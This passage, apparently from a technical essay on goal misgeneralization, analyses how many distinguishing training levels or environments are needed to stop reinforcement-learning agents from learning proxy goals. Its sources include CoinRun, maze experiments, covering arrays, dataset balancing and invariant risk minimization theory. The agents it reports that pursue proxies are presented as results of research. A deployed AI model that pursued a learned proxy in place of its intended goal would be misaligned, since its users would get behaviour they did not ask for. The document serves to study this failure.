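The figures for CoinRun and the other games differ partly because they measure different things. The 2 percent in CoinRun is the smallest share that Langosco and colleagues tried, and it brought a large improvement. The 1 and 10 percent are estimates of where performance starts to fall as the share shrinks. The threshold in CoinRun might be well below 2 percent, which would make the contrast with Cheese in the Corner even greater.

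The games also differ in how much an agent has to learn before it can drop the proxy. A mouse whose cheese is nearly always in the corner has mostly practised routes to that corner, so it needs new skills as well as a new goal to fetch cheese from elsewhere. A mouse that follows the dish already knows how to reach any part of the maze, and a CoinRun agent already crosses the whole level, so both mainly have to change what they head for. This would explain why Cheese in the Corner needs the largest share of the three, but nobody has tested it directly.

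It wouldn't explain Keys and Chests, where the mouse already travels all over the maze. The reason there may be that following the proxy loses less reward. A mouse that spends 30 steps on useless keys before opening a chest still gets 97 percent of the chest's reward, as long as the episode doesn't run out of time. By the formula above, a proxy that loses so little reward can persist despite a much larger share of distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also point out that an agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance in these levels, because they contain so few chests.

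Langosco and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times as high as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did, and a bonus for acting unpredictably ten times as large as in the two cheese games. An agent that acts more randomly will more often come across a coin or a piece of cheese that it would have missed by following its proxy. The larger bonus can't be the whole explanation either, since agents in Keys and Chests were trained with it and still needed about 10 percent.

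Even within one game, the threshold depends on what the agent sees. The 1 percent threshold for Cheese on a Dish comes from agents whose observations encoded the dish six times, and agents that saw it encoded only once needed a smaller share. Each percentage describes a particular combination of game, proxy and learner, so none is a safe guide for a new task.

### More training at the same share

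A designer who can't raise the share of levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy can still train for longer, so that the agent encounters more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in Cheese on a Dish, extending training with domain randomization from 200 million to 1.5 billion steps.

With a share of 0.1 percent, the agents gradually stopped chasing the dish during training. This fits the theorem if longer training brings the policy closer to the optimum, reducing ε. Extra training helped less as the share shrank. Even after 1.5 billion steps, the agents remained more prone to goal misgeneralization than agents trained for 200 million steps with most of the paper's regret-based methods, which look for levels where the agent falls far short of the best possible return.

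These results might seem to show that the share matters more than the number, but the numbers fit a simpler explanation as well:

| Share of distinguishing levels | Training steps | Distinguishing levels met | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 million | About 16,000 | Agents go for the cheese |
| 0.1% | 200 million | About 1,600 | Agents often go for the dish |
| 0.1% | 1,500 million | About 12,000 | Agents have gradually stopped going for the dish |
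| 0.01% | 1,500 million | About 1,200 | Little improvement |

The agents succeeded when they had met more than about 10,000 distinguishing levels and failed when they had met fewer than 2,000. Success in this game may therefore depend on the total number of distinguishing levels met, and a smaller share of them may only mean that training takes longer. Testing this would require training agents at a share of 0.01 percent for about 15 billion steps, so that they meet 12,000 distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed about 40 minutes on one graphics processor for 200 million steps, so such a run would take about 50 hours.

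The number of distinguishing levels an agent sees may not be the only thing that matters. If they make up 0.01 percent of training levels, the agent trains on about 10,000 levels where the proxy works perfectly between one distinguishing level and the next. Each of these could strengthen the habit of following the proxy that the distinguishing level weakened. In the monster experiment, agents still partly followed their proxy after billions of steps, which also suggests that longer training does not always remove a proxy completely.

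A number of distinguishing levels that is enough in one game can be too few in another. In Cheese in the Corner, a share of 1 percent means about 16,000 distinguishing levels, and the mice still ran to the corner. In CoinRun, 2,000 levels were enough for a large improvement. Those 2,000 came from a fixed set, so the agents played each of them many times. If an average episode took 100 steps, 200 million steps would make 2 million episodes, and about 40,000 of them would have had a randomly placed coin. It is not known whether 40,000 different levels would have worked better than 2,000 repeated ones.

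An agent trained on 2 million levels from the generator that displaces the coin in one level out of a thousand would see as many different displaced coins as Langosco and colleagues' agents did. But it would see each one only once if no level were repeated, and running to the end would earn the reward in the other 99.9 percent of levels. The CoinRun experiment does not show that this agent would learn to go for the coin.

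### How far the exceptions must reach

Levels that distinguish the goal from a proxy can be common and numerous but still too similar to each other. How widely these levels varied had very different effects in two games.

In their version of CoinRun, Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within a strip at the right-hand end of the level, in steps of a tenth of the level's length. When the strip covered the last 20 percent, the coin had three possible positions, two of which were short of the end. Agents trained this way went on to collect coins anywhere in the level, so a narrow range was enough.

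Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test in their maze and got a less encouraging result. They placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner and varied its size from 1 to 16. The larger the region, the better the mouse did when the cheese could be anywhere. But the mouse kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

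Neither a low share nor a low number of levels that distinguish the cheese from the corner can explain this. Even a region of four squares would put the cheese outside the corner square in about three quarters of the levels. With 100,000 training levels, that would be about 75,000 levels, far more than the 2,000 that helped so much in CoinRun.

The difference may come from what the two agents see. A CoinRun agent sees a picture of its surroundings, so a coin near the end of the level looks much like a coin in the middle, and an agent that has learned to pick up one will probably pick up the other. In a maze where the mouse sees the whole layout, cheese on a distant square appears in a part of the picture where the mouse has never seen cheese. Shah and colleagues also used a different algorithm, gave the network memory, and trained on about 100 million levels, and any of these might have helped.

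Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on a variant of Cheese in the Corner in which most levels had the cheese in the corner and the few distinguishing levels placed it only within a square region around the corner. The researchers varied the width of this region and tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with domain randomization did poorly at every width.

The narrow range was probably not the main cause, because these agents still failed when the region was widened. Domain randomization had also failed in the main experiments, where the cheese was placed freely, whenever distinguishing levels made up much less than 10 percent of training. Regret-based methods sometimes learned to find the cheese from the same restricted levels by training on them more often. So training with cheese near the corner can teach a mouse to look for cheese farther away, but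 not if such levels are very rare in training.

An agent can learn the goal for some places and not for others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one trained agent from each condition in a single maze, with the cheese on each of 122 squares in turn. Agents trained with a larger distinguishing share found the cheese on more of the squares. Some otherwise successful agents had blind spots, squares where they failed to get the cheese. An average score over random levels would show such an agent as slightly worse than perfect, without revealing that it always fails in the same places.

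A restricted range of levels also leaves a proxy that no amount of training on those levels can remove. Suppose the cheese is always within three squares of the corner. A mouse could then learn to fetch the cheese when it is within three squares of the corner and otherwise run to the corner. Every training level is non-distinguishing for this proxy, so α is exactly 0, even though it may be close to 1 for the proxy of always running to the corner. If the designer widens the region to four squares, this mouse will lose reward on some levels, but a mouse that follows the same rule with a four-square cutoff will not. A single correlated feature, the position of the cheese, therefore produces a series of proxies, one for each distance.

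## Counting the proxies that many features allow

Proxies multiply much faster when a maze has several correlated features, because a rule can combine them. They are easiest to count in a simpler maze, where every level is a corridor that ends in a fork with cheese in one arm. A lamp, a dish, a hum and perhaps many other features are each in one of the two arms. Only whether a feature is in the same arm as the cheese matters, so each feature has two possible values.

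With n features, there are 2^n combinations of answers. For each combination, a rule sends the mouse either to the cheese or to the other arm, so there are 2^(2^n) possible rules. The intended goal is the rule that always leads to the cheese. Another rule, "Enter the arm with the lamp", leads to the cheese only when the lamp is in the same arm.

| Features | Combinations | Possible rules |
|---|---|---|
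| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | About 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | About 10^308 |
| 20 | About 1 million | About 10^315,653 |

Each new combination that appears in training halves the number of rules that earn the full reward. If three features are always with the cheese, training includes only one of the eight combinations, and 128 rules fit. If training includes seven combinations, two rules still fit: the intended goal and a rule that goes wrong only in the eighth. Only the intended goal fits once training includes all 2^n combinations of n features. Two million levels, about as many as the longest CoinRun experiment used, could cover every combination of about 20 features at most. For 1,000 features, the number of combinations has 302 digits.

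This argument is correct, but it sets a very high standard because it weights a rule that fails in one strange combination out of a million the same as "enter the arm with the lamp". Ruling out only the simpler proxies takes far fewer levels.

### Random placement and single-feature proxies

Suppose that in each level the designer tosses a coin for each feature to decide which arm it goes in. There are n single-feature proxies, one for each feature the mouse might follow. A proxy survives training if following it would have led to the cheese in every level. We can work out the number of levels needed to remove all n proxies in four steps.

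1. In any one level, the lamp is with the cheese with probability 1/2.
2. The lamp is with the cheese in all of m levels with probability 2^(−m). This is the probability that the lamp proxy survives.
3. The probability that at least one of the n proxies survives is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, n × 2^(−m).
4. This sum is no greater than a chosen failure probability δ if m is at least log₂(n/δ).

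For 1,000 features and a failure probability of 1 percent, log₂(100,000) is 16.6, so 17 levels are enough. For a million features, 27 are enough. Doubling the number of features adds only one level, because each level eliminates about half of the remaining proxies. Including opposite proxies, such as "avoid the arm with the lamp", doubles the number to rule out, so it also adds only one level.

The features don't have to be independent for this to work. If the lamp and the dish always move together but are away from the cheese half the time, both single-feature proxies fail just as quickly. But no level will separate the lamp from the dish, and some of the more complicated proxies fail only on levels that do.

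### Conditional proxies and the interaction order

Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese except when the lamp and the dish are both in the other arm and the hum is with the cheese. The interaction order, written k, is the number of features that must take particular values together before a proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior. For this mouse k is 3, because it goes wrong only when the lamp, the dish and the hum are all in those positions.

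If the features are placed by coin toss, these three values occur together in one level out of eight, and the proxy survives m levels with probability (7/8)^m. In general, a proxy of order k survives with probability (1 − 2^(−k))^m. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k features out of n and 2^k ways to assign their values, so there are C(n, k) × 2^k such proxies. Adding up their survival probabilities as before shows that all of them are gone, except with probability δ, once

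m ≥ ln( C(n, k) × 2^k / δ ) / −ln(1 − 2^(−k))

The table applies this formula to 1,000 features with δ at 1 percent.

| Interaction order k | Number of proxies | Share of levels that reveal each one | Levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1/2 | 18 |
| 2 | About 2 million | 1/4 | 67 |
| 3 | About 1.3 billion | 1/8 | 192 |
| 4 | About 660 billion | 1/16 | 494 |
| 6 | About 9 × 10^16 | 1/64 | 2,770 |
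| 10 | About 3 × 10^26 | 1/1,024 | About 67,000 |

The number of levels needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features, but exponentially with the interaction order, k. With k at 3, the formula gives 86 levels for 10 features, 192 for 1,000 and 348 for a million. Each increase of one in k more than doubles the number of levels.

The huge number of high-order proxies adds little to the number of levels needed. If each of the 3 × 10^26 proxies of order 10 failed in half of the levels, 95 levels would remove them all. Removing them takes 67,000 levels because each one fails in only one level out of 1,024, which is its distinguishing share, α. A designer choosing how many levels to generate should therefore estimate the failure rate of the proxy that fails least often, rather than count the proxies.

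The number of levels needed grows exponentially even without random placement. Each level shows only one of the 2^k combinations of any k features, so even a perfectly planned training set needs at least 2^k levels to show them all, or 1,024 when k is 10.

*Partial Covering Arrays* (Sarkar, Colbourn and colleagues, 2016) proves that a design can be much smaller if it may miss a small fraction of the combinations. For random placement with k at 10, about 4,700 levels show 99 percent of the combinations on average, however many features there are. But with 1,000 features, the missing 1 percent still corresponds to more than 10^24 proxies. That may be acceptable if the situations an agent meets later are as random as its training, since each of these proxies would then rarely matter. It is riskier if someone, or some regularity in the world, keeps producing one of the missing combinations.

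### Choosing the levels deliberately

Software testers face the same counting problem. A program may have hundreds of settings, too many to test in every combination, and some faults appear only when several settings have particular values. Testers therefore use a covering array, which is a table where each row is a test and each column is a setting. For any k columns, every combination of their values appears in at least one row. For the fork maze, each row would be a level and each column a feature.

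*Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays* (Sarkar and Colbourn, 2016) proves that such tables can be small, using almost the same argument as the random-placement bound. If the average number of combinations missing from a randomly filled table is below 1, some table must have none missing, because the number missing is always a whole number. For 1,000 yes-or-no features with k at 3, such a table exists with 158 rows. Random placement needs 192 levels because it has to succeed 99 percent of the time, while the proof needs only one table that works.

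Planning can greatly reduce the number of levels needed. For yes-or-no features taken in pairs, the exact minimum is the smallest N for which n is no greater than C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉). For 1,000 features this gives 14 levels, compared with 67 for random placement. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Testing* describes a system with 34 on-off switches, which has about 17 billion possible settings. A planned set of 33 tests covers every combination of settings for any three switches, and 85 tests do the same for any four. By the formula above, random testing would need 116 and 281 tests for the same coverage with 99 percent confidence.

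Features with more than two values take more tests to cover, because k features with v values each have v^k combinations instead of 2^k. Kuhn's simplified pizza order has ten choices, with two to six options each, and 184,320 possible orders. Covering every combination of options for any two choices takes 32 tests. For any three, four, five and six choices, it takes 150, 570, 2,413 and 8,330 tests, so raising k by one in this example multiplies the number of tests by roughly four.

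Random placement is also useful as a first stage. Sarkar and Colbourn consider 54 features with three values each and k = 6, for which the random bound is 17,236 rows. If 12,402 rows are random and each combination still missing gets a row of its own, the total falls to 13,162, because reaching the last few combinations by chance takes more rows than adding them directly. The same approach would work for training levels if the generator let the designer request a particular combination.

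A logarithmic number of environments can also be enough when a goal assigns a different value to every state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer who tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In a single environment, infinitely many reward functions can explain that behaviour. But if the observer can choose where every action leads, a number of environments proportional to log(d/ε) is enough to find the reward of each of d states to within ε, apart from the choice of units and zero point.

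The method makes the agent choose between pairs of states. With d states, one environment can hold d/2 such choices, and each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. The observer finds the worst state in the same way. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between that state and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst one. Adjusting the odds of these gambles narrows down all the values at once. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, each of the three stages takes about seven environments, for a total of about 21.

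This number is small partly because each environment contains all d states and the observer sees the agent's choice in every one. If each of the 2^n combinations of features were a separate state, using 21 or 100 environments could still involve work that grows exponentially with n. The method also assumes that the agent already behaves optimally for one fixed reward function, so it shows how to identify a goal rather than how to train one. Amin and Singh call such complete control over an environment unrealistic. When they let the observer only place walls in a 10-by-10 grid, the best result from a single maze was off by more than 5 for some state's reward, on a scale where the highest reward was 10.

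### How many factors cause real software faults

Covering arrays are practical for software because most faults are triggered by a combination of only a few variables. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a program that fails only when the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300. The faulty line is nested inside both conditions, so testing each variable separately may not reach it.

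In 1999, NIST began studying how many variables are involved in real failures. In one NASA application, a single value triggered 67 percent of the failures. Combinations of up to two values accounted for 93 percent, and combinations of up to three for 98 percent. In the other applications, it took combinations of up to four to six values to account for all the failures. Kuhn and colleagues warn that testing only pairs may miss 10 to 40 percent of bugs or more. According to NIST's *Combinatorial testing* page, the early studies found no failure that needed more than six variables, and nobody has found one since.

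NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", but notes that they can still miss defects. *Combinatorial testing for building reliable systems*, a review by Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues (2024), reports that such testing can detect nearly as many faults as exhaustive testing with 20 to 700 times fewer tests.

If the same were true of learned goals, the problem would be manageable. With 1,000 features that a designer can place at random, fewer than 3,000 levels would rule out every conditional proxy up to order 6. But the evidence from software may not apply to learned goals, for several reasons.

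A neural network adds up many inputs at every layer, so it can easily represent a rule that depends on many features at once. Programmers rarely write such rules, because they write conditions such as "if the pressure is below 10" one at a time. Suppose the mouse gives each arm a score, with 50 points for the cheese and 1 point for each of 100 other features, and enters the arm with the higher score. The mouse will leave the cheese only if at least 76 of the features are in the other arm, which happens in about one random level out of 11 million. The fault would probably not appear in two million training levels. If someone later puts the cheese in one arm and all 100 other features in the other, the mouse will go the wrong way every time.

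The example also shows a drawback of placing features independently. Random placement produces plenty of levels in which about half of the features are away from the cheese, but almost none in which nearly all of them are. A designer could add a few of these rare levels on purpose, but in general it isn't obvious which unusual levels a particular network needs.

Testers also know which settings a program has, whereas a designer may not have noticed every feature that accompanies the cheese. A covering array for the lamp and the dish would leave the hum correlated with the cheese. An engineer needs only one failed test to know that the program has a fault, but one level in which the lamp is away from the cheese changes the mouse's policy only slightly. In the experiments with a single proxy, agents often needed thousands of such levels.

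The proxies that agents learn in practice may be low-order. Langosco and colleagues expect learned proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, for example because they use simpler features. A rule that depends on one conspicuous lamp fits this description better than a rule with ten conditions. But no study comparable to NIST's has counted the features involved when trained agents pursue the wrong goal, so the typical interaction order of learned proxies is unknown.

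### When features can't vary independently

All the low counts above depend on breaking many correlations in the same level. With independent placement, a random level separates the cheese from about 500 of 1,000 features, and each single-feature proxy has a distinguishing share of one half. A designer often can't arrange this. Recorded data may contain only occasional exceptions to the correlations, or a generator may be able to move only one object at a time.

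In the worst case, each distinguishing level breaks only one proxy. Each proxy then needs its own share of the training set, and these shares can't add up to more than 100 percent. The training set could cover at most 50 proxies if each needed 2 percent, the share that helped so much in CoinRun, and at most 10 if each needed 10 percent, as in two of the maze games.

This calculation is illustrative, and no experiment has tested it. Agents in the earlier experiments had one known proxy each. With many proxies, a mouse that learns to disregard the lamp might find it easier to disregard the dish as well. It might also find this harder, because a level that breaks only the lamp proxy still rewards it for following the dish, the hum and the other proxies. The calculation does show how much depends on breaking several proxies together. The average level would have to break 20 proxies to give each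 of 1,000 features a 2 percent share, and 100 to give each a 10 percent share.

The same thresholds would also limit what independent placement can do. A conditional proxy of order k fails in 2^(−k) of the levels, which is 12.5 percent for order 3, 6.3 percent for order 4, 3.1 percent for order 5 and 1.6 percent for order 6. If agents needed a proxy to fail in 10 percent of levels, independent placement would be reliable only up to order 3. If they needed 2 percent, it would be reliable up to order 5. This extrapolation is equally untested, but it suggests that even many examples of a combination could teach the agent little if they made up too small a share of the training set.

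Between these extremes, a designer may be able to move every feature independently but only rarely. That can be enough to remove simple proxies and still be almost useless against combinations. Suppose each of 1,000 features is away from the cheese in 2 percent of levels. About 570 levels then remove all the single-feature proxies with 99 percent confidence. Other proxies fail only when three particular features are all away, which happens in about 8 levels out of a million. Removing all of those takes about 2.9 million levels, compared with fewer than 200 if each feature were away in half the levels, as with coin tosses.

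Some combinations can't occur. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) describes how software testers list such constraints and leave out the test cases that violate them. This reduces the number of tests, and it is safe if the program can never encounter the excluded combinations. In training, however, a constraint may apply only to the generator, so the mouse may well meet a lamp without cheese later.

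### The debate over balanced language data

Language researchers have debated a similar problem in datasets of labelled text. Each text corresponds to a level, its label to the arm with the cheese, and its words to the features. A model trained to label film reviews as positive or negative might rely on the word "amazing" instead of the meaning of the review.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in a language understanding task every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, because context can always reverse what the word suggests. In their ideal dataset, no single word, not even "amazing", would by itself help predict a text's label.

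They also show why people rarely produce such data. In their model, a person collects texts from an ideal source but sometimes rejects one that combines a certain word with a certain label. If there are two labels and the rejection probability is r, the word appears with the other label 1/(2 − r) of the time. With r at 0.1, this is 52.6 percent instead of 50. Collecting more text in the same way doesn't change this share, but makes the bias easier to detect. Chance typically shifts the share by about 5 percentage points among 100 appearances of the word, which is enough to hide the bias, but by only 0.5 points among 10,000.

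Gardner and colleagues tested for such correlations in SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They found many more words with these correlations than earlier methods had. They then gave a trained model single words as input. Words strongly associated with a label raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with weakly associated words. The researchers acknowledge that single words are unnatural input, but the result suggests that even weak correlations influence a model.

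One remedy is to edit existing texts slightly and label them again, much as a designer might move one object in a maze. Gardner and colleagues prove, under strong independence assumptions, that such edits remove the bias if they change the label about half the time. Edits to a set of yes-or-no questions changed the label 43 percent of the time for the median word, and most of the correlations disappeared. The correlations in a set of film reviews, where edits changed the label every time, were about as common as before.

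Without such edits, even a large dataset is unlikely to contain two examples that differ in exactly one feature. Gardner and colleagues point out that the chance of finding such a pair falls rapidly towards zero as features are added. With 50 yes-or-no features and a million random examples, the expected number of pairs is about 0.02, so the data can't directly show what changing one feature does. A million examples can still rule out every single-feature proxy, as the random-placement bound shows, but many rules that are more complicated will still fit the data.

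In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that balancing single words isn't enough. They give a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can memorize the four pairs without learning what "not" means, and then it will probably classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs would remove this shortcut but leave shortcuts based on three words, and so on for higher interaction orders.

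Schwartz and Stanovsky then argue that balancing everything would destroy the task. Suppose the right answer is 1 when exactly one of two features is present. Neither feature is informative alone, but together they determine the answer. To balance the pair as well, every combination would have to appear equally often with both answers, which would leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing could remove all the shortcuts and preserve the task. They doubt this would be desirable, since a model should know that people are usually happy to receive a gift, despite exceptions.

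The fork maze avoids this problem because its designer knows which feature should matter. When the lamp, the dish and the hum are placed at random, the cheese still predicts the reward perfectly in every combination. Balancing destroys the signal only if it includes the features that define the task. In language, the same words are often both shortcut and evidence, so the two are much harder to separate.

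In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) replies to Gardner and colleagues with a related point about short reviews such as "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with positive labels. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the label unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Only the correlation with "pizza" is an artifact that a designer should want to remove.

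Making every word uninformative in Eisenstein's small example would take three coincidences: pizza and other foods receive equally favourable reviews, negation is equally common in positive and negative reviews, and exactly half of the reviews contain a negation. The number of such conditions grows with the grammar, so a realistic dataset would almost never satisfy them all. Eisenstein concludes that someone who understands the task has to pick out the harmful correlations. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that the label depends on some of the features that mislead models. A model should not treat these features as irrelevant, and balancing them away would also be wrong.

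These replies weaken the most pessimistic conclusion. A designer only has to balance the features that the intended goal should ignore. But someone has to identify those features, and the effort needed to handle high-order combinations still grows exponentially.

### Rules that fit and rules that networks learn

Every count in this section is about which rules fit the training data, not which of those rules a network will learn. The counts can therefore overstate or understate the risk that a network learns a proxy.

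A network can fail even when the data rule out every simple proxy. Seventeen well-chosen levels are enough to rule out 1,000 single-feature proxies, but a large network could memorize the correct turn in each level and learn nothing about cheese. The bound does not cover this kind of memorization.

A network can also avoid an astronomical number of rules that fit its training but fail everywhere else. The CoinRun agents did this when they solved nearly all new levels, because their inductive biases favoured regularities that hold across levels.

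The same biases can favour a proxy. Gardner and colleagues note that a learner biased towards simple rules will tend to pick one whose output rarely changes when a single feature changes, even if the correct rule is more sensitive. In the fork maze, this bias would help by counting against rules with ten conditions, which take the most levels to exclude. It would not count against "enter the arm with the lamp", which is as simple as the intended goal and may be easier to learn if the lamp is easier to see than the cheese.

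## How many environments invariant learning needs per spurious dimension

In the fork maze, the cheese always marks the correct arm, so one level with the lamp in the other arm refutes the lamp proxy. In most recorded data, no feature predicts the answer every time, so a single exception proves little. A learner can still compare several data sources to see which correlations stay the same across them. There are theorems about how many sources this takes, and the number varies enormously depending on what changes between the sources.

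### Stable and unstable correlations

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows are in green pastures and most of the camels are in deserts, so a network can classify the pictures by their background, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose that 80 percent of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90 percent of those photographed in another. The difference suggests that grass isn't part of what makes an animal a cow, whereas the animal's shape predicts the label equally well in both countries. The common practice of shuffling the two collections together destroys this evidence.

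Each collection is an environment, a source of data with its own correlations between features and the correct answer. An environment usually contains many examples. In a maze task, it would be a generator setting, such as "the dish is with the cheese in 80 percent of levels", rather than a single level. A feature is invariant if its relation to the answer is the same in every environment, and spurious if that relation changes. The spurious dimension, d_s, is the number of independent directions in which the spurious features vary.

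Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the data and picks the predictor with the lowest average error, whether or not the correlations it uses are stable. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a feature X₁ influences the answer Y, and Y influences a second feature X₂. Two training environments differ only in how much X₁ and Y vary. The best linear predictor from both features has weights of 0.09 on X₁ and 0.91 on X₂ in one environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the other. ERM therefore relies almost entirely on X₂, and its predictions go wrong when something other than Y changes X₂. If the predictor uses only X₁, the best weight is 1 in both environments.

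Invariant risk minimization (IRM) turns this observation into a training rule. The predictor has two parts: a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. If R^e is the average error in environment e, IRM solves this problem:

minimize Σ_e R^e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: for every training environment e, no other classifier w̄ has a lower error R^e(w̄ ∘ Φ) than w.

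IRM looks for features on which a single classifier is optimal in each environment separately, and among these it chooses those with the lowest total error. This constraint is hard to enforce exactly, so the practical version replaces it with a penalty, multiplied by a constant λ, that grows with how far the classifier is from the optimum in each environment.

### A case with two spurious dimensions

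A small example shows how IRM can fail with too few environments. It follows the model used for the theorems in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020). The label is binary, every feature has Gaussian noise, the learner knows which environment each example comes from, and each environment supplies unlimited examples.

Suppose a mouse at the fork can't see the cheese and has three clues: the differences between the two arms in smell, brightness and loudness. Each clue has noise with a variance of 1. Smell is the invariant feature because it favours the arm with the cheese by 0.5 on average in every environment. Brightness and loudness are the spurious dimensions. The table gives their averages, which are positive when they favour the arm with the cheese.

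| Environment | Brightness | Loudness | Sum of the two | Best weight for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With this kind of noise, the best weight for a clue is twice its average divided by its variance. The sum of brightness and loudness has a variance of 2, so its best weight in the first two environments is 2 × 1 / 2 = 1. The sum therefore looks exactly as stable as the smell, even though neither brightness nor loudness is stable alone.

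If the mouse trains in the first two environments, it enters the correct arm 69 percent of the time by following the smell alone, and 81 percent of the time by also using the sum. The sum satisfies IRM's constraint and lowers the error, so IRM includes it. ERM learns the same rule, so IRM gains nothing here. Suppose the mouse then enters a maze where brightness points away from the cheese as strongly as it pointed towards it in the first environment, and loudness is uninformative. With this rule, it will be right only 39 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

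Adding the third environment to training shows that the sum is not stable. Brightness and loudness cancel there, so the sum carries no information and its best weight is 0. No other combination of the two clues looks stable either. A combination with weights p₁ and p₂ would need the same average c in all three environments, so p₁ = c, p₂ = c and p₂ − p₁ = c. All three equations are true only if both weights are zero.

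A third environment doesn't always help. If its averages for brightness and loudness were (½, ½) or (2, −1), the two would still sum to 1, as they do at every point on the straight line through (1, 0) and (0, 1). Even a thousand environments on that line would leave the false clue intact.

### One more environment than spurious dimensions

The same reasoning works for any number of spurious dimensions. Let μ_e be the list of average values of the spurious features in environment e, and σ_e² the variance of their noise. A combination of these features with weights p looks stable if, for some constant c,

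p · μ_e = c σ_e² in every training environment e.

Each environment contributes one equation, and p has d_s unknown weights. If there are at most d_s environments and their averages μ_e are linearly independent, the equations have a solution, so some spurious combination appears invariant. With d_s + 1 environments, the only solution is normally p = 0.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this count is exact for IRM when the observed data are a linear mixture of the features. The best solution to the IRM problem uses only the invariant features if there are more than d_s environments, and otherwise it also uses spurious ones. The guarantee for more than d_s environments excludes degenerate cases, such as environments on a line in the mouse's maze.

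IRM gains little from environments below the threshold. With E environments, a representation can satisfy the constraint while keeping d_s + 1 − E spurious dimensions, or 991 of 1,000 with 10 environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a predictor can satisfy the constraint while ignoring the invariant features. Unless one label is much more common than the other, this predictor makes fewer errors than the invariant predictor in any environment where its combination of spurious features is more informative than the invariant features. In their simulations, this remained possible until the number of environments was close to d_s minus the number of invariant dimensions.

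The researchers tested the threshold on artificial data with three invariant and six spurious dimensions. The invariant features gave 71.9 percent accuracy, and the spurious ones allowed almost perfect accuracy as long as the correlations held. With up to six environments, IRM generally did about as badly as ERM when the researchers reversed the spurious correlations. With more than six, it performed much more like the ideal invariant predictor. IRM occasionally found the invariant solution with exactly six, perhaps because the misleading solution had shrunk to a single point that the training algorithm could miss. Having enough environments did not guarantee success, because IRM often collapsed into the ERM solution unless the researchers tuned λ and the learning rate carefully.

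The original IRM paper has a weaker guarantee. If the data have d dimensions and the representation keeps r of them, an invariance found in more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments holds in all environments. With 100 dimensions, this requires more than 52 environments if the representation keeps 50 dimensions, and more than 100 if it keeps 10. Rosenfeld and colleagues object that the theorem doesn't show that IRM will find a representation with a particular r.

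Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic and remark that two environments were often enough in practice. Their main example uses images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The colour agrees with the label 80 percent of the time in one training environment and 90 percent in the other. Colour amounts to one spurious dimension, so the d_s + 1 rule would also suggest two environments, although the theorem doesn't strictly apply to images.

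Another of their experiments fits the rule less well. It had ten invariant and ten spurious dimensions, for which the original theorem requires more than 12 environments. With three environments, IRM recovered the correct weights more accurately than ERM in all eight versions of the test, usually by orders of magnitude. The theorems cover the worst arrangement of features, and a particular data set may need fewer environments.

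### Finding the spurious directions directly

IRM looks for a classifier that works in every environment. Another approach is to find the directions in which the data change between environments and discard them. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) does this for the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues. In each environment, the method averages the examples that share a given label. The invariant features contribute the same amount to each environment's average, so any difference between the averages must come from spurious features. The method finds the directions in which the averages differ, removes them from the data and trains an ordinary classifier on the rest.

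For the mouse, the averages from two environments lie on a line and reveal one spurious direction. Three averages that aren't on one line reveal both spurious directions. In general, it takes d_s + 1 points to span d_s dimensions, so this method needs d_s + 1 environments, as IRM does. It needs no assumption about the noise variances, and its calculations can't get stuck in a poor solution the way IRM's training can.

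A task with more possible answers, or classes, can need fewer environments. With m classes, E environments supply E − 1 directions per class, or m(E − 1) in total. If those directions are linearly independent, ⌈d_s/m⌉ + 1 environments are enough to reveal every spurious direction. With 1,000 spurious dimensions and 10 classes, that is 101 environments instead of 1,001. The mouse's two arms don't reduce the number, because the averages for "left" and "right" are mirror images and reveal the same directions.

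Comparing variances can reveal much more than comparing averages. Suppose the noise in brightness and loudness has a variance of 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second, while the noise in smell stays the same. The variance then differs between the two environments along every spurious direction but not along the invariant one. Wang and colleagues prove that a second version of their method, which compares the spread of the data, needs only two such environments for any number of spurious dimensions.

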